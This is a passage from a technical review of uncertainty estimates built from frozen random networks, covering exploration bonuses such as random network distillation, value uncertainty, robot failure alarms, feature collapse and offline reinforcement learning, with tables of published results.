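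In a nonlinear network, the distance the weights move doesn't determine how much the function changes. For example, a neuron that outputs $a\max(0, wx)$ computes the same function with $a = 1, w = 1$ as with $a = 10, w = 0.1$. Removing its contribution requires moving a weight by 1 in the first case, but moving $w$ by only 0.1 in the second. The squared distances are 1 and 0.01, so the penalty for removing the same part of the random function is 100 times smaller in the second case. A frozen network doesn't have this problem because training can't change it.

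Some of the frozen networks' advantage may also come from a larger prior. Their outputs were multiplied by a tuned prior scale of 10, while the penalty pulled weights towards ordinary starting values, with no such multiplier. Tuning the penalty's strength made little difference, but a stronger penalty doesn't enlarge the random function it preserves.

#### Swinging up a pole

In the second test, a pole hangs from a cart and the agent has to swing it upright. The agent loses 0.1 for moving the cart and earns a reward only while the pole is nearly upright, the cart is near the centre and both are moving slowly. Doing nothing earns zero, so an agent without a reason to explore soon learns to stay still.

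The ensemble with frozen networks learned the task. The same ensemble without them never earned a positive return, and neither did D4PG, then a leading algorithm for continuous control, or a single Q-network with random exploration. The inputs here are positions, angles and speeds, so the networks have to generalize between similar states. This result is therefore better evidence than the grid result that a random function can still have an effect after training on nearby data, although the inputs have only a few dimensions.

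#### Montezuma's Revenge

The third test was the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the agent sees only the screen and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Osband and colleagues varied the prior scale and averaged scores over three seeds. Adding a frozen network to the ensemble greatly changed the agent's behaviour and improved its score.

Three seeds is a small sample for this game. When Burda and colleagues ran one of their agents with ten seeds instead of five, the average score changed a lot. They think early choices, such as leaving the first room to the left or the right, dominate the results, though small differences in the code may also have contributed to the change. They list the 2018 ensemble among the methods that matched, but did not beat, a 2016 agent that explored 15 rooms.

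### RND as an exploration bonus

Burda and colleagues reported the highest scores of 2018 on several hard Atari games with random network distillation (RND). A typical experiment used nearly two billion frames. The table compares RND with two versions of the same learning algorithm, one with no bonus and one with a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation.

| Game | RND | No bonus | Next-observation bonus | Average human |
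|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |

The RND bonus clearly helped in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents that received the bonus but no reward from the game found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms, and one found 21. This is good evidence that the imitation error is higher in new rooms than in familiar ones.

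The scores also depend on choices unrelated to uncertainty. Burda and colleagues estimated future game rewards and future bonuses separately so that each could have its own discount factor. Raising the factor for game rewards from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the score, but raising the factor for bonuses as well lowered it.

The bonus worked for short-term decisions but not for long plans. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key can be used only once. To finish the level, the agent has to save two keys for the last two doors and give up the immediate reward for opening easier ones. The bonus was too small to make up for that lost reward, so the agents rarely saved the keys.

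### Value uncertainty from one frozen network

RND measures how unfamiliar the current state is, but an agent deciding whether to take on a task also needs to know about the states it will reach later. An ensemble of Q-networks captures this value uncertainty, at the expense of training many networks. Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, estimate it with one frozen and one trained network:

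1. Draw a random network $g(s,a,z)$ and freeze it. The input $z$ identifies the policy, or the task, under evaluation.
2. For each recorded step from state $s$ to state $s'$, draw the action $a'$ that the policy would take next, and create an artificial reward, $g(s,a,z) - \gamma g(s',a',z)$.
3. Train a second network, $u$, to predict the total future artificial reward, using its own prediction at $s'$ as part of the target.
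4. Use $(u-g)^2$ as the uncertainty.

The frozen network is itself the correct value function for these rewards. If the data cover everything the policy would do, $u$ can recover $g$. Otherwise, an error remains where the policy leaves the data, and training passes it back to earlier states. On a recorded step, subtracting $g$ from both sides of the update gives

$$u(s,a,z) - g(s,a,z) = \gamma\,\big[u(s',a',z) - g(s',a',z)\big].$$

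Suppose a policy follows the recorded data for two steps and then takes an action that isn't in the data. If the error for that action is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.7, the error is 0.7 one step earlier and 0.49 two steps earlier. An RND predictor that fits its training data would have no error at either earlier step, because both are in the data.

Zanger and colleagues prove that, at infinite width, this method matches an ensemble of Q-networks trained on the same data, just as RND matches a plain ensemble. The proof assumes fixed data, as the RND proof does, and also a fixed policy, so it covers learning from recorded data but not exploration.

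#### Rejecting tasks

The method was tested on a grid world in which the agent has to open a door of a given colour. The recorded data came from a policy that was expert at most tasks but consistently failed at some, such as opening doors on the north wall. Before starting, the agent could reject a fixed number of door colours, and it then received one of the remaining tasks. The table shows average returns on the smallest and largest grids.

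| Method for rejecting tasks | Size 5 | Size 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| RND | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| RND with an added prior on its uncertainty | 10.41 | 5.64 |
| Ensemble with prior functions, 3 members | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble with prior functions, 15 members | 10.50 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble with prior functions, 35 members | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| Universal value-function uncertainties | 10.54 | 6.72 |

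The new method matched the ensemble of 35, with differences within the confidence intervals. Plain RND did worse than random rejection at every grid size. Most combinations of task and layout were in the data, including those the recorded policy handled badly, so novelty was a poor predictor of which tasks would fail.

The theorem concerns plain ensembles, but every ensemble in the table has prior functions. The experiment therefore can't show how much the prior functions improved the ensembles, or whether the new method would beat a plain ensemble of the same size.

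### What returns reveal about calibration

In an ensemble with calibrated value estimates, the error is about as large as the disagreement among members. An agent that follows one member at a time can earn high returns without this calibration. It needs only enough disagreement, in the right states, for some members to assign the highest value to an untried action.

Suppose a familiar action is worth 0 and the ensemble members' values for an untried action are normally distributed around 0. Half the members prefer the untried action whether the standard deviation is 1 or 10, so the agent behaves the same way even though the variance differs by a factor of 100. If the familiar action is worth 0.5 instead, 31% of members prefer the untried action when the standard deviation is 1, and 48% when it is 10.

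RND's returns are even less informative about the size of the uncertainty, because the agent normalizes its bonus. Rejecting a fixed number of tasks uses only their ranking by uncertainty. A more direct test would be to run the policy many times from unfamiliar states and compare the average returns with the ensemble's predictions and their spread.

Returns show whether the ensemble members disagreed enough to change the agent's decisions. On the pole task, the two ensembles differed only in whether they included frozen networks, and only the ensemble with frozen networks learned. This is strong evidence that the plain ensemble lacked useful disagreement there. A low return alone would be weaker evidence of poor uncertainty, because an agent can have good uncertainty estimates and still score low, as the agent with exact visit counts did.

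### Failure alarms for robots

An exploring agent seeks out states with high uncertainty, while a robot might need to stop in them or hand control to a person. Deciding when to do so requires a threshold, so the size of the uncertainty matters as well as how it ranks states. Few studies have tested frozen random networks for this purpose, and the main ones concern imitation learning, in which a robot learns from recorded demonstrations.

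Two studies from 2025 set the alarm threshold using conformal prediction. The developer records the uncertainty score during successful attempts and picks a threshold that a new successful attempt would cross with at most a chosen probability, such as 5%. This guarantee holds only if the new attempt is made under the same conditions. It limits false alarms but not missed failures.

#### RND among other scores

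Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, compared nine failure scores on four simulated tasks and tested most of them on two real ones, folding a towel and wiping up a spill. Their RND model takes the robot's observations and planned actions as input, and they trained it only on successful demonstrations. To create unfamiliar conditions, they raised the camera 10 cm during simulated attempts. On the real robot, they crumpled the towel and added a spatula in the folding task, and replaced the usual white or grey towel with a green one in the spill task.

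RND was among the three most accurate scores in 10 of 16 simulated comparisons and 8 of 12 on the real robot. It came first in two of the simulated comparisons and none of the real ones. Xu and colleagues' proposed score, which estimates how typical an observation is of successful attempts, reached the top three slightly more often and came first far more often. RND usually raised the alarm before a successful attempt would have ended, but later than their score did.

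Choosing the best score for each case after the fact gave an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone, so an alarm that ignores its input gets 50%. A developer who had to commit to RND in advance should expect lower accuracy, because RND would not be the best score in every case.

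False alarms were the larger problem. On the real robot, thresholds set under familiar conditions often flagged most attempts under unfamiliar ones, and some methods flagged almost every successful attempt. Xu and colleagues point out that these successes were often slow and jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable. Setting a new threshold from successful attempts in the new conditions helped, but developers can do this only for changes they have foreseen.

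#### Combining RND with the robot's own indecision

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) applies RND to the internal features that a robot's policy extracts from its camera images. The method, FIPER, combines the RND score with the entropy of the actions that the policy might take next, which is high when those actions vary widely. It sums each score over recent steps and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds.

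They tested it on three simulated and two real tasks. To train the predictor and set the thresholds, they used 50 successful attempts for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. The table gives averages over the five tasks, with the alarm time expressed as a fraction of the maximum attempt length.

| Score | Balanced accuracy | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|
| RND on observations | 67% | 0.18 |
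| RND on planned actions | 62% | 0.34 |
| The score proposed by Xu and colleagues | 69% | 0.35 |
| Action entropy | 74% | 0.25 |
| FIPER | 78% | 0.30 |

RND on observations gave the earliest alarms of the methods in the table, but it was not very accurate alone. Its accuracy ranged from 55% on a task with a T-shaped object to 80% on pushing a chair. On the T-shaped object task, its average alarm came 2% of the way into an attempt, which suggests that it flagged nearly every attempt right away.

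FIPER's result depends strongly on the threshold:

| Type of threshold | Failures caught | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate setting, varies over time | 91% | 35% |
| Conformal, varies over time | 72% | 16% |
| Conformal, constant | 59% | 13% |

If one attempt in ten fails, the most accurate setting produces about 3.5 false alarms for every failure it catches, and the first conformal setting produces two. These ratios are calculated from the published rates. They could be lower under familiar conditions, because the tests deliberately included unfamiliar ones.

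The conformal guarantee doesn't cover the most accurate setting. Römer and colleagues also reused the predictor's training attempts to set its thresholds. They report that this worked well, but a predictor usually has smaller errors on its training data than on new data, so the thresholds could be too low and cause extra false alarms. They also chose the length of the recent window and the type of threshold by performance on the test tasks, which makes every method's accuracy somewhat optimistic.

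#### Unfamiliar does not mean failing

A robot may handle an unfamiliar object well, so an RND score that correctly marks the object as unfamiliar can still cause a false alarm. Römer and colleagues found that on average their RND score was higher for failures under familiar conditions than for successes under unfamiliar ones, as a failure alarm requires. But the result with the T-shaped object shows that this average doesn't guarantee a usable alarm on every task.

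In *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026), an anomaly detector flags unusual observations, and a vision-language model then discards those that don't threaten the task. The second stage can remove false alarms, but it can't recover failures that the detector missed.

#### The missing comparison with ensembles

Neither of the 2025 robot studies tested an ensemble. Xu and colleagues left ensembles out because of the computation they require and because Ciosek and colleagues had found that random-prior fitting performed better. But Ciosek and colleagues tested on small photographs and did not use the ensemble's disagreement, so their finding is weak evidence about a robot whose inputs change over time as it acts. The door-opening tests did include ensembles, and plain RND did worse than even the smallest one.

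The robot studies measure how often the alarm detects a failure, but not how often a person who took over after the alarm would have had enough time to prevent it.

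## Studies of what a network treats as far from the data

A frozen random network defines a measure of similarity between two inputs, the covariance between its outputs at them. If a new input has a high covariance with the training inputs, the data nearly determine the network's output there, so the uncertainty is low even if the input looks very strange to a person. If the covariance is low, the uncertainty stays high even if the input differs only trivially from the training data. An uncertainty estimate can be conservative relative to the network's own prior and still be too low in the first case or too high in the second.

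### Distance as an angle

Take the earlier example of an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and no biases. For inputs of any length, its output covariance is

$$\mathcal{K}(x,x') = \|x\|\,\|x'\|\,c(\rho),$$

where $\rho$ is the angle between the inputs and $c(\rho)$ is the covariance given earlier for inputs of length 1. With a single training input $x_1$ and a noiseless label, the formula for the posterior variance gives

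$$v(x) = \|x\|^2 - \frac{\big(\|x\|\,\|x_1\|\,c(\rho)\big)^2}{\|x_1\|^2} = \|x\|^2\,\big[1 - c(\rho)^2\big].$$

The length of the training input cancels. The share of the prior variance that remains depends only on the angle and is zero at $\rho = 0$. The table gives the variance for a training input of length 1.

| Angle | Length of the new input | Distance from the training input | Posterior variance |
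|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1,000 | 999 | 0 |
| 10° | 1 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 10° | 10 | 9.0 | 2.9 |
| 60° | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 60° | 10 | 9.5 | 63 |

The most distant input has no uncertainty, while an input one unit away keeps 63% of its prior variance. Deeper networks without biases behave the same way, but with a different function of the angle.

Label noise matters when a threshold is set on the variance. With a noise variance of 0.01, the variance at an angle of zero is about $0.01\|x\|^2$. This is only 1% of the prior variance, but for an input of length 1,000 it is about 9,900, which would exceed most thresholds.

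Biases also preserve some uncertainty at scaled-up copies of a training input. Zanger and colleagues' definition of a wide network includes a bias in every layer, with an adjustable scale. In the one-hidden-layer example, a standard normal bias in each hidden unit acts like an extra input that always equals 1. The training input $x_1$ becomes $(x_1, 1)$ and $10x_1$ becomes $(10x_1, 1)$, with an angle of 39 degrees between them. About 35% of the prior variance remains at the longer input, and the share approaches 43% as that input gets longer.

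Preprocessing can matter just as much, because the angle is measured from the origin. The inputs $(11, 10)$ and $(9, 10)$ are less than 6 degrees apart, so training on one leaves about 1% of the prior variance at the other. If the developer first subtracts the mean, $(10, 10)$, the inputs become $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, which point in opposite directions, and training on one leaves all the prior variance at the other.

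### A gap inside the data

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, show a similar failure in trained networks. They trained an ordinary RND model on points from a circle and mapped its error over the plane. A good novelty score should be low near the data and high beyond some distance from the nearest training input. The error was high in some areas outside the circle, but in the empty middle it was about as low as on the circle.

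The angle formula gives one explanation, though Jeong and colleagues give another. Without biases, the predictor and the target both scale with the length of the input. If the squared error is $e$ at a point on a circle of radius 1, it is $r^2e$ at radius $r$ in the same direction, so the error shrinks towards the centre and grows outside the circle. With biases, this would hold only approximately.

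Jeong and colleagues attribute the failure to a predictor that extrapolates the target too well. They derive the expected error from the same variance formula that governs wide ensembles, with the target's covariance in place of the starting kernel. Then they split the errors on the training inputs into patterns, the eigenvectors of the predictor's NTK matrix. With a weight penalty $\lambda$, the error left in pattern $i$ is proportional to

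$$\left(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda_i+\lambda}\right)^2 q_i,$$

where $\lambda_i$ measures how easily the predictor fits the pattern and $q_i$ is the target's variance along it. With $\lambda = 1$, a pattern with $\lambda_i = 10$ keeps less than 1% of its variance as error, while one with $\lambda_i = 0.1$ keeps 83%. A smooth random target has most of its variance in the easy patterns, so little error survives.

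This decomposition describes errors at the training inputs, where a novelty score should be low. Ordinary RND also has no weight penalty, and with $\lambda = 0$ every term in the decomposition is zero. The variance formula is therefore more direct evidence about new inputs, though the decomposition is suggestive.

#### A target with an adjustable scale

Their remedy replaces the random network with random cosine waves. Output $j$ of the target is $\sqrt2\cos(\omega_j\cdot x + b_j)$, where the frequency $\omega_j$ and shift $b_j$ are random. If the frequencies are normal with standard deviation $1/\alpha$, the covariance between two inputs is $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2\alpha^2)$. This covariance falls with the Euclidean distance between the inputs, and a larger bandwidth $\alpha$ makes it fall more slowly.

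The table below uses the variance formula to show what this changes in the one-hidden-layer example without biases, for a single training input of length 1. Like the analysis by Jeong and colleagues, the calculation leaves out the predictor's own starting function.

| New input | Ordinary random target | Cosines, $\alpha=0.5$ | Cosines, $\alpha=1$ | Cosines, $\alpha=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° away, same length | 0.65 | 1.09 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
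| Same direction, ten times as long | 0 | 101 | 101 | 101 |

The predictor is the same in every column. It extrapolates linearly in the known direction, which matches an ordinary random network exactly but is badly wrong for a cosine.

In a small two-dimensional test, the correlation between the measured error and the formula's value rose from about 0.65 with 4 outputs to about 0.97 with 64. Small bandwidths gave noisy maps of the error, and large ones blurred the edge of the data. A developer therefore still has to choose the distance at which an input counts as new.

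### Feature collapse

Many systems apply the random function to features that another network has learned, not to the raw input. Suppose that network maps an unfamiliar input $x_*$ and a training input $x_1$ to the same features, $\phi(x_*) = \phi(x_1)$. The frozen and trainable parts of each ensemble member depend only on these features, so each member makes the same prediction for $x_*$ as for $x_1$. If the members agree on $x_1$, they also agree on $x_*$, however large the prior scale.

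Near-collapse is almost as bad. If the features of two inputs are a distance $\delta$ apart and no member's output changes by more than $L$ per unit of feature distance, the standard deviation across members can rise by at most $L\delta$ from one input to the other. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $L = 5$, it can rise by at most 0.05.

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, illustrate the problem with two clusters of points in the plane, one per class, and a grid of unrelated points around them. An unconstrained network squeezed the whole plane onto a line. One marked point that had been far from both clusters landed on top of the training data.

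Feature collapse has been studied in deep kernel learning, which puts a Gaussian process on top of a network's features and trains both together. The training objective itself encourages the network to map different inputs to similar features. Once the model fits the data, the remaining term to minimise is the logarithm of the determinant of the covariance matrix, and the determinant shrinks as features move together. With two training points, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the determinant is 1.02 when their covariance is 0, 0.21 when it is 0.9 and 0.02 when it is 1. This argument doesn't carry over directly to an ordinary classifier, which has a different objective, but training a classifier also does little to preserve differences between inputs that don't help predict their labels.

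#### Constraining the features

One way to prevent collapse is to make the feature extractor roughly preserve distances, so that for some constants $\ell$ and $L$

$$\ell\,\|x-x'\| \le \|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\| \le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

van Amersfoort and colleagues use residual connections and spectral normalization. A residual layer outputs $x + h(x)$, its input plus a correction. Spectral normalization rescales the weights to limit how steep $h$ can be. If $h$ changes by at most half the distance between two inputs, the layer can't bring them closer than half their original distance, or push them further apart than one and a half times it.

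The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. After ten such layers, it allows the distance between two inputs to be anywhere from about a thousandth ($0.5^{10}$) to about 58 times the original. It also can't hold strictly for typical image classifiers, which reduce the number of dimensions. No continuous function can do that and still give every input a different output. The classifier in these experiments reduces the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image to 640 features. Reversible networks avoid the reduction, but they need much more memory and can be hard to train.

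Spectral normalization also has to cover every layer that can stretch distances. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that batch normalization, which rescales each channel during training, could multiply differences by up to about 12, so they limited it as well.

They tested two kinds of deep kernel learning with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data:

| Method | AUROC, unconstrained features | AUROC, constrained features |
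|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | 0.498 | 0.959 |
| GPDNN | 0.876 | 0.958 |

Without the constraint, SV-DKL did no better than chance at detecting unfamiliar images, even though it classified 93.6% of the familiar ones correctly. High accuracy on familiar data therefore doesn't show that a network's features are suited to detecting unfamiliar data. But the constrained models used a Wide ResNet, while the unconstrained ones used VGG-19, an older design without residual connections. The gain reflects the whole change, so the table can't be used to determine how much of it is due to spectral normalization.

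#### Output layers that measure distance

Constrained features are useful only if the output layer's uncertainty increases with distance from the training data, a property called distance awareness. A softmax layer lacks this property. In a two-dimensional test, the predictions of an ordinary residual network with a softmax output were certain everywhere except on the boundary between the classes.

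SNGP, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, combines constrained features with an approximate Gaussian process. Its output layer multiplies the features by fixed random weights, applies cosines and passes the result to a trained linear layer, so it too contains a frozen random component. Because the linear layer has a fixed number of weights, enough data will determine all of them, and the uncertainty then shrinks everywhere, including where there is no data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues showed this on a one-dimensional problem with a gap in the training inputs. SNGP's uncertainty in the gap was wide with 1,000 training points, but with a million it was indistinguishable from its uncertainty on the data.

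Their own method, DUE, represents the Gaussian process by a small set of reference points and doesn't have this problem. Its uncertainty in the gap stayed about the same at both sizes. On CIFAR-10 it needed only ten reference points and ran 3% slower than an ordinary classifier.

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, a related method with no random part, fits one normal distribution per class to the constrained features. It treats an input as unfamiliar if its features have low density under these distributions. Like SNGP and DUE, it can detect only the differences between inputs that the features preserve.

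#### Random functions of the raw input

A frozen network that takes the raw input can separate two inputs with identical features, which is why the ImageNet epinet includes networks that take pixels as input. How much this helps depends on the random network's own measure of similarity. Suppose two images have length 1 and lie 10 degrees apart. In the one-hidden-layer example, the frozen function's values at the two images differ by a random amount with variance $2 - 2c(10°)$, or 0.03. If one image is known and the trainable part treats the other, unfamiliar image as the same, the frozen network adds only this much disagreement at a prior scale of 1.

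A larger prior scale increases this disagreement, but it increases disagreement about harmless pixel changes in the same proportion. This may be one reason the epinet barely detected foreign classes on ImageNet.

#### Random functions of pretrained features

Frozen features from a large pretrained model avoid one cause of collapse, because training on the new task can't change them, but any collapse that happened during pretraining remains. Jeong and colleagues point out that these features define their own covariance. This covariance works well when the differences lost in pretraining are irrelevant to the new task, but it has no setting for how far an input must be from the data to count as new.

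In *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024) tested small ensembles of output layers on one shared network. They used a loss term that pushes the output layers' predictions apart on chosen inputs, rather than frozen random functions. They found that training only the output layers is enough for a pretrained network that has been regularized against feature collapse. This fits the argument above, since no loss can make output layers disagree about an input whose features match those of a familiar one.

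Applying the push to the training data could make the model underfit. The push worked better on unlabelled images from another source, or on training images with their patches shuffled. A frozen random function needs no such examples, but it doesn't let the developer specify where they want disagreement.

### Nuisance novelty

Preserving every difference in the input causes the opposite error. Changes that don't matter to the task, such as a new background or pixel noise, raise the uncertainty.

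The angle example shows how little noise this takes. Suppose the part of an image that matters has length 1, and 100 other pixels each carry independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The combined noise also has a length of about 1, so two views of the same scene are about 60 degrees apart. After training on one view, 63% of the prior variance remains at the next view, and after training on ten, about 43% remains.

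A target with a bandwidth makes the trade-off explicit. Jeong and colleagues calculate the average covariance between two noisy views of one state, with $q$ noise dimensions of standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\left(1+\frac{2\sigma^2}{\alpha^2}\right)^{-q/2}.$$

The table uses this formula with $\sigma = 0.1$ and $q = 1{,}000$ to compare two views of one state with views of two states 3 units apart.

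| Bandwidth | Same state, new noise | Different state, new noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for everything | 0.00005 | Almost 0 |
| 10 for everything | 0.905 | 0.865 |
| 1 for the state, 10 for the noise | 0.905 | 0.010 |

A small bandwidth makes every view look new, while a large one makes a different state look almost as familiar as the same state. Separate bandwidths solve the problem, but only if the developer already knows which parts of the input are noise. Jeong and colleagues suggest learning this from repeated observations or altered copies of the input.

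Research on novelty detection describes the same problem in terms of content and style. In *Robust Novelty Detection through Style-Conscious Feature Ranking*, Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues (2023) score each feature of a large pretrained model by how much its distribution differs between environments. Discarding the features that varied most improved detection of changes in content. In *A Contrastive Teacher-Student Framework for Novelty Detection under Style Shifts*, Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025) report that detectors often do much worse after small changes in the environment. They explain that a detector trained only on familiar data can learn the data's dominant style in place of its content. Their method creates artificial outliers with the familiar style but different content, and trains the detector to separate them from the familiar data.

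Both methods add information about what matters, either from several environments or from constructed examples. An untrained network has no access to such information.

#### Unpredictable or unfamiliar?

The frozen target in RND solves only one version of the television problem described earlier, which Burda and colleagues call the "noisy TV" problem. It handles unpredictable events with familiar outcomes, such as coin flips, but not an endless stream of new images, because each image is unfamiliar.

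If a screen shows one of two pictures at random, coded as 0 and 1, a model that predicts the next picture does best by outputting 0.5, and its squared error stays at 0.25 however long it trains. RND predicts a fixed function of the picture that actually appeared, so its error falls towards zero once the predictor has trained on both. This doesn't carry over to static, where each frame is a new input.

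| What the agent sees | Error in predicting the next observation | RND error |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar, predictable screen | Low | Low |
| One of two familiar screens at random | Stays high | Falls towards zero |
| A fresh random image every time | Stays high | Stays high unless the predictor generalizes across such images |
| A new room | High at first | High at first |

Burda and colleagues observed the second case in Montezuma's Revenge. Their version of the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action at random. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because it couldn't predict whether one more step would take it across the boundary. This helps explain its low score. RND's much higher score is good evidence that RND handles random transitions between familiar screens.

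*Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* (2024) defines the noisy TV as a screen that shows unique images indefinitely and describes it as a known problem for novelty-seeking methods. Jeong and colleagues say their choice of target doesn't remove this problem, since any variation that is hard for the predictor will keep the error high, whether or not it is relevant.

An agent can also keep returning to rare events. Burda and colleagues noticed that once an RND agent had collected all the rewards it could reach reliably, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or moving between laser gates. They suggest that these dangerous moments are rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach. The bonus doesn't show whether a state is rare, noisy or slow to learn. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that the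 RND bonus is an unnormalized distance, not a count of visits, and that how fast it declines depends on how the predictor learns.

### A dispute about unseen actions

Learning from a fixed log of past behaviour, known as offline reinforcement learning, is a useful test because the developer knows which actions are in the log. An agent's value estimates for actions outside it can be far too high, and the agent can't try those actions to correct the mistake. Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, proposed subtracting a novelty bonus $b$ instead of adding it. Their training target is

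$$r + \gamma\,\big[Q(s',a') - b(s',a')\big],$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, $Q$ is the value estimate, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the agent would take there. Subtracting the bonus from the reward would do almost nothing, because every rewarded state and action comes from the log and so has a low bonus.

Rezaeifar and colleagues tested whether random network distillation (RND) could tell logged actions from others on data from a simulated two-legged walker. They kept the logged states and replaced the actions with random ones, with actions shuffled between states, or with the logged actions plus noise. The RND errors for logged and replacement actions overlapped almost completely. The reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input, separated the two much better. They showed this comparison as histograms,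 without a numerical detection score. They suggested that RND might suit images and discrete actions but not continuous control.

In *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Nikulin and colleagues repeated the test on the same dataset and got the opposite result. Their RND model joined the state and the action into one input, and its target and predictor were four-layer networks of the same size. It separated logged actions from altered ones about as well as an ensemble of 25 value networks did.

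The reason for the disagreement is uncertain. In Rezaeifar and colleagues' public code, the predictor had two fewer layers than the target, which could leave a high error even on logged actions. But they didn't list the settings behind their published figure, so Nikulin and colleagues drew no firm conclusion.

#### Detecting an action and steering away from it

Despite its good detection, RND with the same simple input still led to lower scores than CQL, a standard method without an ensemble. Nikulin and colleagues suspected that the actor, the network that chooses actions, couldn't find the actions with a low bonus. To test this, they removed the value estimate, leaving the actor little to do except minimize the bonus. For most designs of the frozen target, the bonus stayed far above its level on logged actions, and the actor's choices could even move further from the log.

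The exception was the target described earlier, in which the state sets a scale and a shift for features computed from the action. With this target, the actor reduced the bonus and reproduced the logged behaviour.

A toy problem with four states and two-dimensional actions suggests why. With the joined input, following the slope of the bonus led to the logged actions only when starting near them, whereas with the scaled and shifted features, the slope pointed towards them from everywhere. The repair changed the shape of the uncertainty between familiar and unfamiliar actions. A detection test can miss this change because it only compares values at chosen points.

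The predictor's design mattered too. With the repaired target, four ways of combining state and action in the predictor gave average scores from 67.3 to 99.9 on six datasets, where 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert. In tasks with low-dimensional states, Nikulin and colleagues found that a predictor larger than the target, which Ciosek and colleagues recommend, sometimes matched the target on unfamiliar inputs as well. They kept the two networks similar in size.

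The full comparison used 18 locomotion datasets and six in which a simulated ant crosses a maze:

| Method | Locomotion | Ant maze |
|---|---|---|
| CQL, no ensemble | 73.6 | 50.6 |
| EDAC, up to 50 value networks | 85.2 | Not reported |
| RORL, up to 20 value networks | 85.7 | 65.2 |
| MSG, an ensemble | Not reported | 83.6 |
| Repaired RND | 85.2 | 76.6 |

The small gap between repaired RND and RORL on locomotion is misleading because RORL's average covers only 15 of the datasets. On those 15, repaired RND averages 82.3. Nikulin and colleagues also chose the bonus weight separately for each dataset, from values as far apart as 0.1 and 25, based on how well the resulting agents performed. A developer who couldn't run several candidate agents in the real environment should expect lower scores.

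#### Random cosines on the same task

Jeong and colleagues tested their cosine target on the same benchmark. It averaged 87.8 on locomotion, against 82.5 for the repaired RND and 85.9 for a variant with several random targets. In the ant mazes it averaged 76.6, against 61.0 for the repaired RND.

Most of that advantage depends on the choice of baseline scores. Jeong and colleagues took theirs from later publications, where the repaired RND scored lower than in the original paper. Against the scores that Nikulin and colleagues reported, the gain is 2.6 points on locomotion and zero in the mazes. Neither comparison is exact, because the newer work used ten random seeds and the older work used four.

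The bandwidth is easier to choose than the weight of the bonus. Jeong and colleagues standardized each input dimension and measured the median distance between pairs of inputs. A bandwidth of half that distance worked about as well as the best one from a full search on 10 of 17 locomotion datasets. The best of a half, a third and a fifth of the distance did so on all 17. With a bandwidth of half the median distance, two inputs a typical distance apart have a covariance of 0.14, so the target's values at most pairs of logged inputs are nearly unrelated.
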